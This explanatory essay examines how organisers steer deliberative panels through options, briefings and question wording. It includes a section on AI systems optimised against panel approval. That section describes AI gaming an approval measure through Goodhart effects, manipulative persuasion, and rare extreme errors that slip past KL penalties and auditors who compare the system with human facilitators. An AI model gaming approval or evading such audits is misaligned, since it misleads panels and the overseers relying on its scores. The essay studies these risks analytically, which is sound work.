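The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, came on a little-discussed question about how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. List and colleagues had expected little change on the issues that had received most attention (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport) because people had already argued about them in daily life. The three polls on these issues offered fewer options, which raises the starting share, but the pattern remained after a rough adjustment for this.

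Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so participants were not simply converging on the same favourite. There is also good evidence that the event itself caused the change. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In each half, the rise on tax sharing came largely or entirely around the time they discussed it.

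The link to agenda control is weaker. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation, so there was no cycle for discussion to remove. List and colleagues infer that deliberation protects against agenda control from simulated groups, in which a Condorcet winner was more likely the closer preferences came to fitting a single line. Nine of the 13 issues came from polls on electricity in Texas, which utility companies had commissioned. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, describe a separate analysis of five British Deliberative Polls, which found mixed results on whether participants' attitudes became more consistent with one another. The evidence that discussion can organise preferences on unfamiliar subjects is fairly good, but no one observed it defeating an agenda setter in these polls.

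### The organiser may supply the line

If members take their shared line from the organiser's briefing, their orderly preferences may be a product of steering. Suppose the favourites on the road-charging panel stay as they were, with 40 members for no charge, 35 for the flat charge and 25 for the charge per mile. The organiser can build the briefing around any of three questions:

| Question in the briefing | Line | Winner and two-way votes |
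|---|---|---|
| How much traffic would each option remove? | No charge, flat charge, charge per mile | Flat charge beats no charge 60–40 and charge per mile 75–25 |
| How closely would payment follow distance driven? | Flat charge, no charge, charge per mile | No charge beats flat charge 65–35 and charge per mile 75–25 |
| What would one short trip cost? | No charge, charge per mile, flat charge | Charge per mile beats no charge 60–40 and flat charge 65–35 |

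In the second row, "no charge" falls in the middle because drivers would still pay fuel duty, which already rises with distance. All three questions are reasonable, and each puts a different option in the middle. Members who accept the line never rank the middle option last, so it wins unless a majority has the same end option as its favourite. The organiser can therefore get any of the three outcomes without a cycle and without changing any member's favourite.

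The organiser succeeds only if members adopt the line she offers. The polls show that the options alone do not determine the line, but they do not show how readily people adopt one they are offered. Three of the Texas polls asked about the same four policies: renewable energy, conservation, fossil fuel plants and buying electricity from elsewhere. After deliberation, the line that fitted the most participants put conservation between fossil fuels and renewables in one poll, renewables between fossil fuels and conservation in another, and fossil fuels between conservation and buying electricity in the third. Local circumstances could explain the difference. So could chance, because the best line may have fitted only a few more participants than the next best.

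The line also moved in the Australian poll. At first, a directly elected president came between a president appointed by parliament and the Queen. By the end, the appointed president was in the middle and had replaced the elected one as the Condorcet winner. People who had answered the first survey but did not attend kept both the old line and the old winner. The appointed president would now have won on any line, because that option had 209 of the 327 recorded first choices. Something at the event, whether good arguments or a slanted presentation, changed both the line and the favourites.

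List and colleagues consider a related worry, that participants merely copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. On every issue they could check, the share of participants on a single line rose more among the better informed, by an average of 15 points compared with 5 among the less informed. This is good evidence against copying, but it does not rule out the influence of the briefing, since the people who learned most from it may also have absorbed most of its way of dividing up the subject. The rises were also largest where the options had a fairly natural order, which List and colleagues attribute to wording that presented them as matters of degree. Whoever writes the options can choose such wording.

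In the best-known published criticism of meta-agreement, *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) accept that deliberation may make preferences more single-peaked, but doubt that shared understanding is the cause, because members would have to agree on too much. If everyone on the panel agreed that only traffic mattered, and agreed on how each option would affect it, they would all choose the same option. To disagree along one line, they need two opposed values, such as clear roads and cheap driving. They must also understand both values in the same way and agree that every gain in one is a loss in the other. A member would not fit on this line if they thought a charge per mile would both clear more traffic and cost most drivers less than a flat charge.

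Ottonelli and Porello point out that many political disputes are about such facts, and others are about what words like "equality" mean. A procedure that needs one line has to settle these disputes or ignore them, and it may treat members who still see the matter differently as irrational. They observe that political parties' left–right axis is "purposely created" to reduce many values to one dimension. Someone who prepares a briefing for a panel could do the same, though Ottonelli and Porello do not accuse organisers of choosing the line.

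Defenders have partly anticipated this. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) defend this higher-level agreement, which they call meta-consensus. It includes accepting that an opponent's values are legitimate and that her disputed beliefs are credible. They discuss critics such as the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who warned that the interests of the powerful can easily be presented as the common good. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that both the content of a meta-consensus and the way people reach it need critical scrutiny. They thereby concede that an orderly set of preferences is not enough to show that the process was sound, so the defence depends on the rules of the procedure.

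### What the rules of a Deliberative Poll take away

In Fishkin's design, much of the scrutiny happens before the event, when the advisory committee vets the briefing materials. Its members are stakeholders who disagree about the issue, so each side knows its own best arguments and has a reason to look for what the other has left out. If the council's draft omitted the study of what a road charge would cost night-shift workers, a hospital union on the committee would probably notice.

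The committee can balance only the positions that its members hold. A motoring association and a clean-air charity may have argued about traffic for years, and both may be content with a briefing built around that argument. If nobody speaks for people who drive once a week, nobody may ask what a short trip would cost. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* reports that Fishkin and his colleagues had a group of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals for a poll on American democratic reforms. That group was balanced by ideology, but all its members came from one profession. If the organiser appoints the committee, she may also be able to decide which disagreements it represents.

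Participants work in small groups to write questions for the competing experts, so they can ask about something the briefing left out. If an expert slants the evidence, a rival can correct her in front of everyone. But this works only if the experts really compete. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* reports that organisers of mini-publics often choose experts case by case, without being accountable to anyone. It adds that a balanced panel guards against the experts' ideological biases but would not stop an outside interest from buying influence over them, although nobody has yet observed this in a mini-public.

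The organisers assign participants to small groups at random. This rules out the method in Plott and Merlob's experiments, where the administrator decided who sat on each subcommittee. Moderators are trained to intervene as little as possible and not to steer people towards or away from consensus. The groups have to agree only on which questions to ask the experts.

Participants in a Deliberative Poll then give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, and the result is a count of their individual answers. A participant can therefore disagree with everyone at her table without their knowing. On a panel that must reach consensus, members may give way because they are tired or outnumbered, and whoever drafts the joint statement can slant it. When the questionnaire asks for full rankings, as in the polls that List and colleagues studied, researchers can work out which option would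 win each two-way vote. The organiser then cannot steer the result through the order of votes. She also cannot adapt her proposals as she learns what members want.

Participants cannot change the options either. The design takes away the organiser's control over sequence and most of her control over the write-up, but makes her initial choice of options harder to undo. The advisory committee therefore has to examine the questionnaire as closely as the briefing.

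Researchers cannot tell from changes of opinion whether these safeguards work because, as Myers and Mendelberg point out, people who deliberate well may end up confirmed in their original view. They recommend judging the process instead. For a Deliberative Poll, this would mean checking who sat on the committee, what its members objected to and what the organiser changed in response. To test for steering through the shared line, researchers could compare equally accurate briefings organised around different questions.

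### No campaigns to fund and no careers to protect

Some defenders rely more on who takes part than on how the event is designed. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* sets out this argument, drawing on the political theorists Arash Abizadeh, David Owen and Graham Smith. Elected politicians often need money for campaigns, which gives donors influence over them, but people chosen by lot have no campaign to fund. Politicians and civil servants may also have long careers, during which an interest group can build up favours and expectations. A panel member serves for only a few weekends, and even a permanent body can replace its members frequently.

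Power is also more evenly spread in a mini-public. Its members have roughly equal standing and no whip to tell them how to vote, whereas a lobby that wins over a minister or party leader may gain a whole party's votes. To reverse the road-charging panel's 60–40 majority for some kind of charge, a lobby would have to change at least 11 votes, and if the ballot were secret, it could not check that the members it had paid voted as agreed.

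The usual reply is that panel members also face no election that would punish corruption. A politician who takes a bribe risks losing her seat, while a panel member will soon leave the panel anyway. The political theorist Cristina Lafont stresses the lack of an election, and Umbers adds that short service makes members much less visible than politicians, so the public has little chance to hold them to account. Landa and Pevnick conclude that members have no strong incentive to resist someone who tries to capture them.

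Evidence from legislatures gives this reply some support. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* cites a 2011 study by Miller and colleagues of the lower chambers of US state legislatures, which found that shorter term limits shifted power from legislators to organised interest groups. The comparison with mini-publics is imperfect, because a legislator who reaches her term limit may still want another office or a job with a lobbying firm. But short service gives both legislators and mini-public members less time to work out whom to trust.

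The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Panel members have no donors to pressure them, but they also have no voters to punish them for giving in to pressure from elsewhere. Which matters more probably depends on the stakes. A lobby has little reason to bribe panel members if the council can ignore their advice, and much more if their decision is binding.

Neither argument applies much to the organiser. The lottery selects the members, but the council chooses the operator, which may want another contract next year. Facilitators, who are often professional consultants, can face the same commercial pressure. A lobby that could not hope to bribe 11 panel members in secret might find it easier to influence the few people who write the briefing.

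## The view that a deliberative standard breaks down when an AI is optimised against it

An AI system could write a thousand versions of the road-charging panel's briefing. Testing them all on real panels would be impractical, but a developer could test them on simulated participants, like those in Leike's proposal, and keep the version those participants approve of most. Developers already have measures of this kind that they could optimise for. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that it predicts a group will endorse, and DeliberationBench scores language models against the results of deliberation.

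Many alignment researchers doubt that a deliberative standard would remain reliable if a capable system were trained to meet it. They argue that approval reflects both merit and error, so selecting for approval also selects for error. A capable system that chooses the information and the framing can deliberately increase that error.

### Approval as merit plus error

A briefing pack has merit to the extent that it helps the panel reach its considered judgement. Its approval is how highly participants rate it after deliberating. The two differ because participants may like a pack for its tone or for confirming what they already thought, and because some test groups rate more generously than others. Error is the difference between them, so approval = merit + error.

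Suppose merit and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Approval, their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the pack with the highest approval out of 1,000 scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average. Merit and error have the same variance, so each contributes half on average, or 2.3.

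A developer who treats the 4.6 as the pack's merit thinks the pack is twice as good as it is. But a pack chosen at random would have an average merit of 0, and the best of the thousand would have a merit of only about 3.2. Selection by approval has achieved 70 per cent of that maximum, so error alone does not make it a bad method.

The result is worse if the system can enlarge the error. Suppose it presents the material in ways that make approval vary more for reasons unrelated to merit, and the standard deviation of the error rises to 3. The best of 1,000 packs now scores about 10.3 for approval. Merit accounts for only a tenth of the variance in approval, so it contributes about 1.0 of that score. Approval has more than doubled while merit has fallen by more than half, and a developer who watches only approval will think the system has improved.

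### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. The first calculation above is an example of the simplest, which they call regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes it as the easiest form to beat because Bayes's rule gives the right correction. Any inexact measure will produce a gap between score and true value, but a developer who knows how noisy approval is can look at a score of 4.6 and expect a true value of 2.3.

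Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the usual relationship no longer holds. Among packs that people write, the ones members find easiest to follow may well be the best, because only someone who understands road pricing can explain it simply. An AI system searching for the easiest possible pack would go far beyond that sample and might arrive at one with no conflicting figures. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. The developer may have learned a rule that is only roughly right, such as "clearer is better", from ordinary cases where the exceptions hardly mattered. Or the relationship itself may change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Both are harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, since a developer who has seen only ordinary packs has little data for calculating the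 discount.

A developer can also go wrong through causal Goodhart, which means acting directly on something that accompanied success but did not cause it. Suppose a city notices that panels whose members speak for roughly equal times reach conclusions that people still endorse a year later. It tells an AI facilitator to equalise speaking times, and the facilitator cuts people off with a timer. If speaking times had been equal because members came well prepared, the timer will equalise them without improving the conclusions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that learns to score answers may reward length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

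Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Suppose the toll-camera company knows that the council will adopt whichever pack wins the most approval. It submits dozens of packs and makes sure that the most appealing ones all recommend cameras, so selecting for approval also selects for cameras. Sometimes the regulator creates the motive, as in the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If a council paid its operator a bonus for high approval, the operator might stop inviting the most divisive speakers.

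A capable AI system trained on approval could be the second party. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this form, because their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Even if the system is not hostile to the panel, a blind search through enough packs will find whatever moves participants, including presentations that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them for that purpose.

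### When the error has a heavy tail

The reassuring figure of 2.3 assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. They are much less rare under a heavy-tailed distribution. Height has a light tail, so if two strangers have an unusually large combined height, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if their combined wealth is a billion pounds, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it. Similarly, when error is heavy-tailed and merit is not, nearly all of the score of a pack with enormous approval is error.

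We can see how much this matters by keeping the bell curve for merit but making the chance that a pack's error exceeds x equal to 1/x², for any x above 1. The table shows the pack with the highest approval under each assumption about error.

| Packs compared | Approval, bell-curve error | Merit, bell-curve error | Typical approval, heavy-tailed error | Merit, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
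| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 38 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,200 | 0.003 |

A wider search keeps finding better packs when the error follows a bell curve, but not when it is heavy-tailed. In that case, the pack selected from a thousand is hardly better than one drawn at random, and the pack selected from a million is worse than the one selected from a hundred.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. They accept every option whose score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. If merit and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average merit of the accepted options falls back to that of all options. If the error has a light enough tail and merit has no upper bound, average merit rises without limit.

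*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about error that follows a power law, as in the table. If the error has a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A council that knew this about its approval ratings would do better to pick a pack with a fairly high score than the highest-scoring one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the effect weak when further optimisation becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful.

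"Catastrophic" may be too strong for the result that Kwa and colleagues prove. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post with the same argument, objected that an outcome no better than not optimising at all is hardly a catastrophe. A panel given such a pack would be about as well informed as one given a pack at random. The main harm would come afterwards, if the council cited the record approval as proof that the panel's conclusion deserved special weight.

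One precaution is to make the AI system behave much like a human organiser. Similarly, when developers train language models on human ratings, they penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by a statistic called KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can also fail if the error is heavy-tailed. In the example above, an error greater than 1,000 has a chance of one in a million. A system that raised the chance to one in a thousand would increase average approval by about 2, while its KL divergence would be only about 0.006. Rarer and larger errors would give the same gain with even less divergence. An auditor who compared the AI facilitator with human ones would find them almost identical in 999 sessions out of 1,000. Kwa and colleagues show that such strategies exist, but not that training would usually produce them.

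Light tails are not enough for safety if error depends on merit. Suppose participants judge excellent and terrible packs without error, but their error on packs within one standard deviation of average merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Among packs scoring above 5, middling ones that participants overrate outnumber excellent ones by more than 10,000 to one. As the search continues, approval keeps rising, but the average merit of the winners levels off and never passes 1. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, put the limit at 0, but with these figures it is 1.

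This kind of dependence may be the more realistic danger. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which predict how people would rate a text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for texts with extremely high scores found only small gains. Yet Gao and colleagues had already shown that optimising against such models eventually makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since set out a version of the theory that does not assume independence. Still, a reward model's rating of a short text is a poor guide to how a panel of people would respond after a weekend of discussion.

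A panel's vote also cannot go above 100 per cent. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded score can prevent their catastrophic result, since the largest errors no longer add anything extra to the score. But a bounded score does not guarantee a good pack. If an excellent pack and a misleading one both win unanimous support, the council cannot use the vote to choose between them.

### Persuasion that corrupts reflection

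Nobody knows whether persuasion has a heavy tail, meaning that a few of the possible ways to present a road charge would move a panel vastly more than the rest. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, gathered evidence on the power of persuasion in *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects if any, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She also expected evolution to have left people with few weaknesses that a stranger could easily exploit. On the other hand, friends and partners probably influence people much more than campaigns do, and no campaign can give every voter that much attention.

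The campaign evidence measures the average effect of messages that people thought of and could afford to deliver, so it is weak evidence about the best of a million messages, each written for one listener. An AI system could also provide the attention that campaigns lack. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system, after which they could report their opinions. Researchers have since begun to measure how well AI systems persuade people, but an average effect does not show how persuasive the most effective messages are.

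One difficulty Barnes saw with training on such reports is that what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe a month later, or what they act on. The closing questionnaire of a Deliberative Poll has the same weakness. A system trained to change the answers people give on the last afternoon could succeed even if its effects wore off within weeks.

Barnes was most worried about a world in which AI systems have no hostile goals and do roughly what their users want. Developers might train these systems on customer feedback, and customers tend to reward being told what they want to hear. People would then reflect on their values with assistants that reinforced their misconceptions, even though no one had set out to manipulate them. Barnes guessed that persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as the usual scenarios in which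 AI systems seek power. She added that it might play a significant part in a quarter of those scenarios, because the two problems overlap.

A developer could penalise a system whenever it convinced people of something false. This works for a claim that anyone can check, such as one about last year's traffic, but not for a claim that a flat charge is unfair to night-shift workers, where the only available test is whether people find the argument convincing after thinking about it. If a matched panel without AI help reached a different conclusion, that would not settle the matter, since the AI might have taught the first panel something or misled it.

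Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks that humanity could lose a great deal because this test is missing. In an exchange with Christiano, he said that failures to deliberate correctly could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. He had in mind people who never notice their mistakes, or who are talked into a bad idea and then ask their AI systems to lock it in. Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 20 per cent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and half from harder ones. He still rated bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment and thought that it received far less investment.

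Neither figure rests on data. Dai and Christiano differ mainly over whether people eventually abandon bad ideas. Dai suspects that good habits of reasoning spread largely because the societies that had them won wars and grew rich. He thinks that without that pressure, standards of argument could drift as fashions do. Christiano sees little evidence of widespread, permanent decline.

### Christiano's shield and its weak points

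Christiano hopes to separate deliberation from competition. People now have to do both at once. A city that spends ten years deciding what kind of place it wants to be may lose its employers to its neighbours in the meantime. In his proposal, aligned AI systems would earn money and provide security on people's behalf while they took as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. Their conclusions would then depend much less on who was winning. He concedes that competition also disciplines deliberation, because groups with badly mistaken beliefs tend to lose, and he finds removing that check somewhat frightening.

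He also concedes that persuasion does not fit neatly on either side. People have to talk to one another to deliberate well, and anyone they talk to may be trying to manipulate them. A shield that kept the road-charging panel from hearing anyone with an interest in the outcome would block the night-shift cleaners as well as the camera company. The shield therefore has to let honest messages through and stop, or at least label, manipulative ones.

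Christiano thinks an AI system could do this if it were about as capable as the attacker's. The attacker produces many messages, predicts the effect of each and sends the most effective, but an equally capable defender can make the same predictions. If both systems predict that a letter will raise support for cameras by ten points whatever the merits of cameras, the defender can tell the panel so, or subtract the ten points when it estimates what the panel would think on ideal reflection. If the defender has all the attacker's information, no message can shift that estimate in a direction the attacker could have foreseen. This applies the earlier Bayesian discount to messages instead of scores.

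The defence is good where its conditions hold, but Christiano lists several ways they may fail. Nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation for the defender to aim at. The attacker may also know things the defender does not, both about other people and about which messages it decided against sending. Suppose the company's system drafts ten letters, each of which an ordinary resident might have written, and sends the one most favourable to cameras. If the letters vary along a bell curve, the chosen one will be about 1.5 standard deviations more favourable than average. The defender cannot see the nine discarded drafts, and residents do sometimes write letters this favourable. Christiano expects the pattern to become visible after several messages. That would help a council that corresponds with the company for years, but a panel that meets for a few weekends might finish before then.

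Dai's objection goes further, imagining an attacker whose AI steers a seemingly normal conversation about right and wrong towards a chosen conclusion. Any error in the argument may be a philosophical one that neither the listener nor the listener's AI can detect. The defender might instead learn what each person would normally say and flag anything unusual. But people who are thinking well sometimes change their minds in unexpected ways, and their own AI might warn them that saying so would make others suspicious. Moral progress would then depend on which changes of view the filters allowed. Christiano replied that he would judge a message by its likely effects, not by whether its author seemed compromised. He also hoped that people could postpone the hardest moral questions until the period of intense competition was over. Judging messages by their effects avoids penalising unusual opinions,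 but it still requires some way to tell when a message has persuaded someone for bad reasons.

A mini-public may also need protection from its own organiser. If the council supplies both the AI system that writes the briefing and the one that checks it, the panel has no independent protection. For Christiano's defence to apply, the members would need a checker that the council did not choose and that can see the drafts the council rejected.

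### Comparison with biased human advisers

Some sceptics think that a persuasive AI would be much like the advisers politicians already have. Technical advisers often exaggerate the dangers in their field and bring political biases to their work. This causes problems but has not destroyed democracy, partly because ministers can ask a rival adviser and can usually follow the argument well enough to judge it. On this view, serious trouble would begin only if events became too fast or complicated for leaders to follow, so that they had to defer to AI systems on nearly everything. The danger would then be that people depended on advice they could not assess, whether or not the systems were especially persuasive.

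Those who are more worried reply that an AI adviser, unlike a human one, might also summarise the minister's documents, screen her messages and help her staff write their reports, so that several apparently independent sources repeated the same error. She would have good reason to trust it, because it had usually been right, and a colleague who checked everything would fall behind. A rival AI system could expose its errors only if it did not share them and someone had arranged for it to be heard.

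The comparison is less reassuring for a panel than for a minister, because panel members have little time to learn which advisers to discount. A panel also benefits from differences among the people who run it. Suppose each of the road panel's 14 facilitators has an independent bias, for or against charging, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average bias then has a standard deviation of 0.27, because the individual biases largely cancel out. If copies of a single AI system run all 14 tables and share one bias, the standard deviation of the average stays at 1. Using a second, independently biased system at half of the tables would reduce it only to 0.71.

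## How far question wording, scope and briefing materials move conclusions

Panel members usually all read the same question and briefing, so a slant in either does not average out as the biases of 14 separate facilitators would. The evidence on how far such a slant moves conclusions is uneven. Researchers have tested wording by randomly assigning people to different versions. They have studied scope by comparing assemblies that also differed in other ways, and briefing materials mostly through transcripts and observers' accounts.

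### Wording, and what happens when people talk

In the best-known framing experiment, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the programme that would save 200 for certain. A second group read about the same two programmes described by the number who would die, and only 22 per cent chose that programme, now described as one under which 400 people would die. The wording caused the difference of 50 percentage points, but each person answered alone, so the experiment does not show how wording affects people who deliberate together.

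The two descriptions of the disease programmes are logically equivalent. A council could similarly describe one scheme as either a £5 charge with £2 off for clean cars or a £3 charge with £2 extra for dirty ones. Political framing more often stresses different considerations, as when a briefing opens with asthma rates instead of the cost to night-shift cleaners. Discussion might deal better with equivalent descriptions than with differences in emphasis, because panel members can use arithmetic to show that the two pricing schemes are the same, but not to settle whether asthma matters more than cleaners' wages.

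The political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this harder kind of framing in 2003, and had some participants discuss the issue in small groups. Participants in the framed conditions read one of two articles about a proposal to reform American campaign finance. One stressed free speech, which the reform might restrict, and the other stressed the influence of special interests, which it might reduce. Among people who did not discuss the issue, those who had read about special interests supported the reform more. Discussion made little difference when everyone in a group had read the same article, but the framing effect disappeared when a group included readers of both.

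This is good causal evidence that discussion can cancel a framing effect, and that whether it does depends on who is in the group. Druckman found a similar pattern in 2004 with disease-type problems, where framing affected mixed groups less than groups whose members had all seen the same version. In the 2003 experiment, the framing effect had also faded when researchers questioned people again about ten days later. That is reassuring for public opinion, but less so for a panel that votes the same weekend it hears the evidence.

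A panel chosen by lot is mixed in age, income and opinion, but everyone on it has the same information kit. In that respect it resembles the groups in which the frame survived. Members will bring their own rival frames to a subject like road charging, which they have heard neighbours argue about, but on an unfamiliar subject the kit may supply nearly everything they know. To reproduce the mixed groups of the experiment, the organiser would have to give different kits to members at the same table.

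Discussion can also leave a frame's effect unchanged or alter it in unexpected ways. Milch and colleagues gave two choice problems to individuals and to groups that already existed outside the laboratory. On a risky choice, the groups were about as sensitive to framing as the individuals. The other problem was whether to receive a benefit sooner or later, framed either as delaying it or as bringing it forward. When the choice was framed as a delay, individuals discounted the future more, but groups whose members had not considered the problem beforehand discounted it less. An organiser who tested a frame on individuals could therefore misjudge which way it would push a group.

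These experiments involve short tasks and brief conversations, so their effects may be larger or smaller in a mini-public that meets for several weekends. Its members have more time to notice a frame, but also to build their reasoning on it.

### Two climate assemblies with different remits

The scope of a deliberation is the range of matters that its question and options allow members to decide. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) compares the national climate assemblies that Britain and France convened in 2019 and 2020, drawing on published materials and what the researchers saw as observers.

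| | Climate Assembly UK | French Citizens' Convention for the Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How to meet the legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice |
| Who settled the question | Parliamentary committees, with an advisory and academic panel | Government representatives and a civil society group |
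| Members | 108 | 150 |
| Who wrote the proposals | Mostly the expert advisers | Mostly the members, with expert and legal help |
| Output | 50 recommendations | 149 measures |

The French question mentioned social justice largely because of the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a proposed carbon tax rise. A civil society group called the Gilets Citoyens negotiated the wording with the government and helped run the convention. In Britain, the committees wanted practical answers that matched national policy, and Parliament was then adopting the 2050 target.

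The French proposals included a law against ecocide, meaning severe destruction of the environment, and extensive regulation of advertising. British members mostly judged scenarios and policies that experts had prepared. They could suggest their own recommendations only in the final session, when no evidence sessions remained to inform them. They approved 39 additional statements, many of which repeated points from earlier sessions.

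Two of the members' suggestions would have brought forward the 2050 date, and neither won a majority. The assembly had heard no evidence in favour of an earlier date, and the whole programme assumed 2050, so these votes do not show that informed citizens considered faster action and rejected it. Fairness, however, became one of the British assembly's main principles although the question did not mention it. Demski and colleagues suggest that expert input may have helped, or that people already care about fairness when they judge climate policies. Even when the question is narrow, members evidently find it easier to bring in a familiar value than to add a policy that nobody has worked out for them.

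The British work on travel shows how pre-written options can shape a result. Members ranked three future scenarios, each combining several policies. Their votes split evenly between "Fast Action" and "Change Cars and Driving", so the final report merged the two, recommending a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a reduction in car use of 2 to 5 per cent per decade. The losing scenario would have cut car use by 10 per cent per decade. The merged recommendation was widely reported, but members had not voted on it in that form. The rankings also don't show whether members were drawn to the date of the ban, the modest cut in driving, or something else in the package.

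Members of the travel group also said whether they agreed that each of 15 policies should be part of reaching net zero, and most won broad support. Demski and colleagues point out that people tend to agree with whatever statements they are given in a survey, a tendency known as acquiescence bias. If that happened here, the experts who wrote the list decided much of what the assembly endorsed.

Some of the members' reasons came from the experts too. One speaker showed a slide saying that air quality would "also improve quickly", and the final report listed this benefit, in almost the same words, as a suggestion from members. Demski and colleagues found several such matches. Members may have repeated these points because they found them convincing, but a reader of the report would assume that members had reached them in discussion.

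The French convention kept clearer records of who had written what. Its working document distinguished members' text from experts' comments and facilitators' notes, and members had the final say over whether to include the lawyers' drafts. As the work went on, members of the consumption group dropped some ideas, revived a version of one as a deposit scheme for glass, and became interested in the emissions embodied in imported goods.

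It is not always clear how proposals survived in the French convention. At one stage, the 28 members of the consumption group scored eight measures for priority. Demski and colleagues write that the five with the highest scores went forward, but they also mark a measure on reuse and recycling as dropped, although its score of 4.11 out of 5 was the fifth highest. Regulating advertising had the lowest score, 3.29, yet it appeared in the final proposals and won 89.6 per cent of the convention's vote.

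Members were free to write proposals, but they did not control how the convention would count their support. The final vote covered blocks of measures instead of individual ones, under rules the steering committee announced late in the process. The advertising block combined a ban on advertising the most polluting products, limits on people's daily exposure to advertising, and labels encouraging them to consume less. A member who liked two of these and disliked the third had no way to say so.

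The comparison covers only two cases, so it cannot show that scope caused the difference in recommendations. Only the British organisers balanced their sample for attitudes to climate change, and the French members turned out to favour climate policies more than the general population did. They might have made bolder proposals under the British question too. Demski and colleagues also describe their account as reflective rather than systematic, and themselves as strong proponents of involving citizens in climate policy. The merged scenarios and copied phrases are firmer evidence because anyone can check them against the documents without having to explain why the two countries differed.

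### Tight and open agendas

A tight agenda fixes most of the issues and perhaps the proposals in advance, while an open one leaves members to develop their own. For *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies. Trade-offs and guiding principles*, Pfeffer (2024) interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, advised or studied climate assemblies. He found that whether they preferred a tight or an open agenda depended on what they thought was holding back climate policy. If a government is willing to act but needs detailed and publicly acceptable proposals, a tight agenda makes the results easier to use. If the government is unwilling to act, an open agenda lets members challenge its assumptions, although the government may then ignore the members.

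Pfeffer also draws on earlier research that supports both open and narrow agendas. The political theorist John Parkinson argued that more open agendas are more legitimate, because defining a problem tightly can mean assuming preferences that many members do not hold. But he noted that open processes tend to produce vaguer conclusions with less practical effect. An evaluation of Climate Assembly UK by Stephen Elstub and colleagues found that covering many issues had reduced the assembly's influence, because officials doubted that members had spent long enough on each. A long list of recommendations also makes it easier for a government to adopt the ones it already favoured.

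The British and French assemblies are not a clean test of this trade-off. According to an assessment that Demski and colleagues cite, the French government fully implemented about 20 per cent of the convention's measures and partly implemented or modified 51 per cent, while 22 per cent were abandoned or still pending. The British assembly had the tighter agenda but received no formal response from the government, although the committees launched further inquiries. President Macron had promised to pass on the French proposals "without filter", which probably affected their implementation more than the openness of the agenda did.

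Pfeffer's interviews are evidence of what experienced people believe, but they don't test what changing an agenda would do. Twelve of the 14 interviewees lived in western Europe, and only two mainly thought that assemblies should disrupt existing politics. Pfeffer treats tight and open features as tools an organiser can combine. The French convention, for instance, began with a question set from above and then gave members considerable freedom.

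An open agenda can also let the most determined members take control. The French organisers had scheduled a discussion of the carbon tax, the original cause of the protests, but removed it after some members objected. It is unclear whether the rest of the convention agreed. Within the consumption group, people chose their own tables and tended to sit with others of similar age, background or outlook. Outsiders can at least read and criticise a tight agenda before the first session, whereas a few confident members can close off a subject and leave little record of it.

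### Who defines the problem in Ireland

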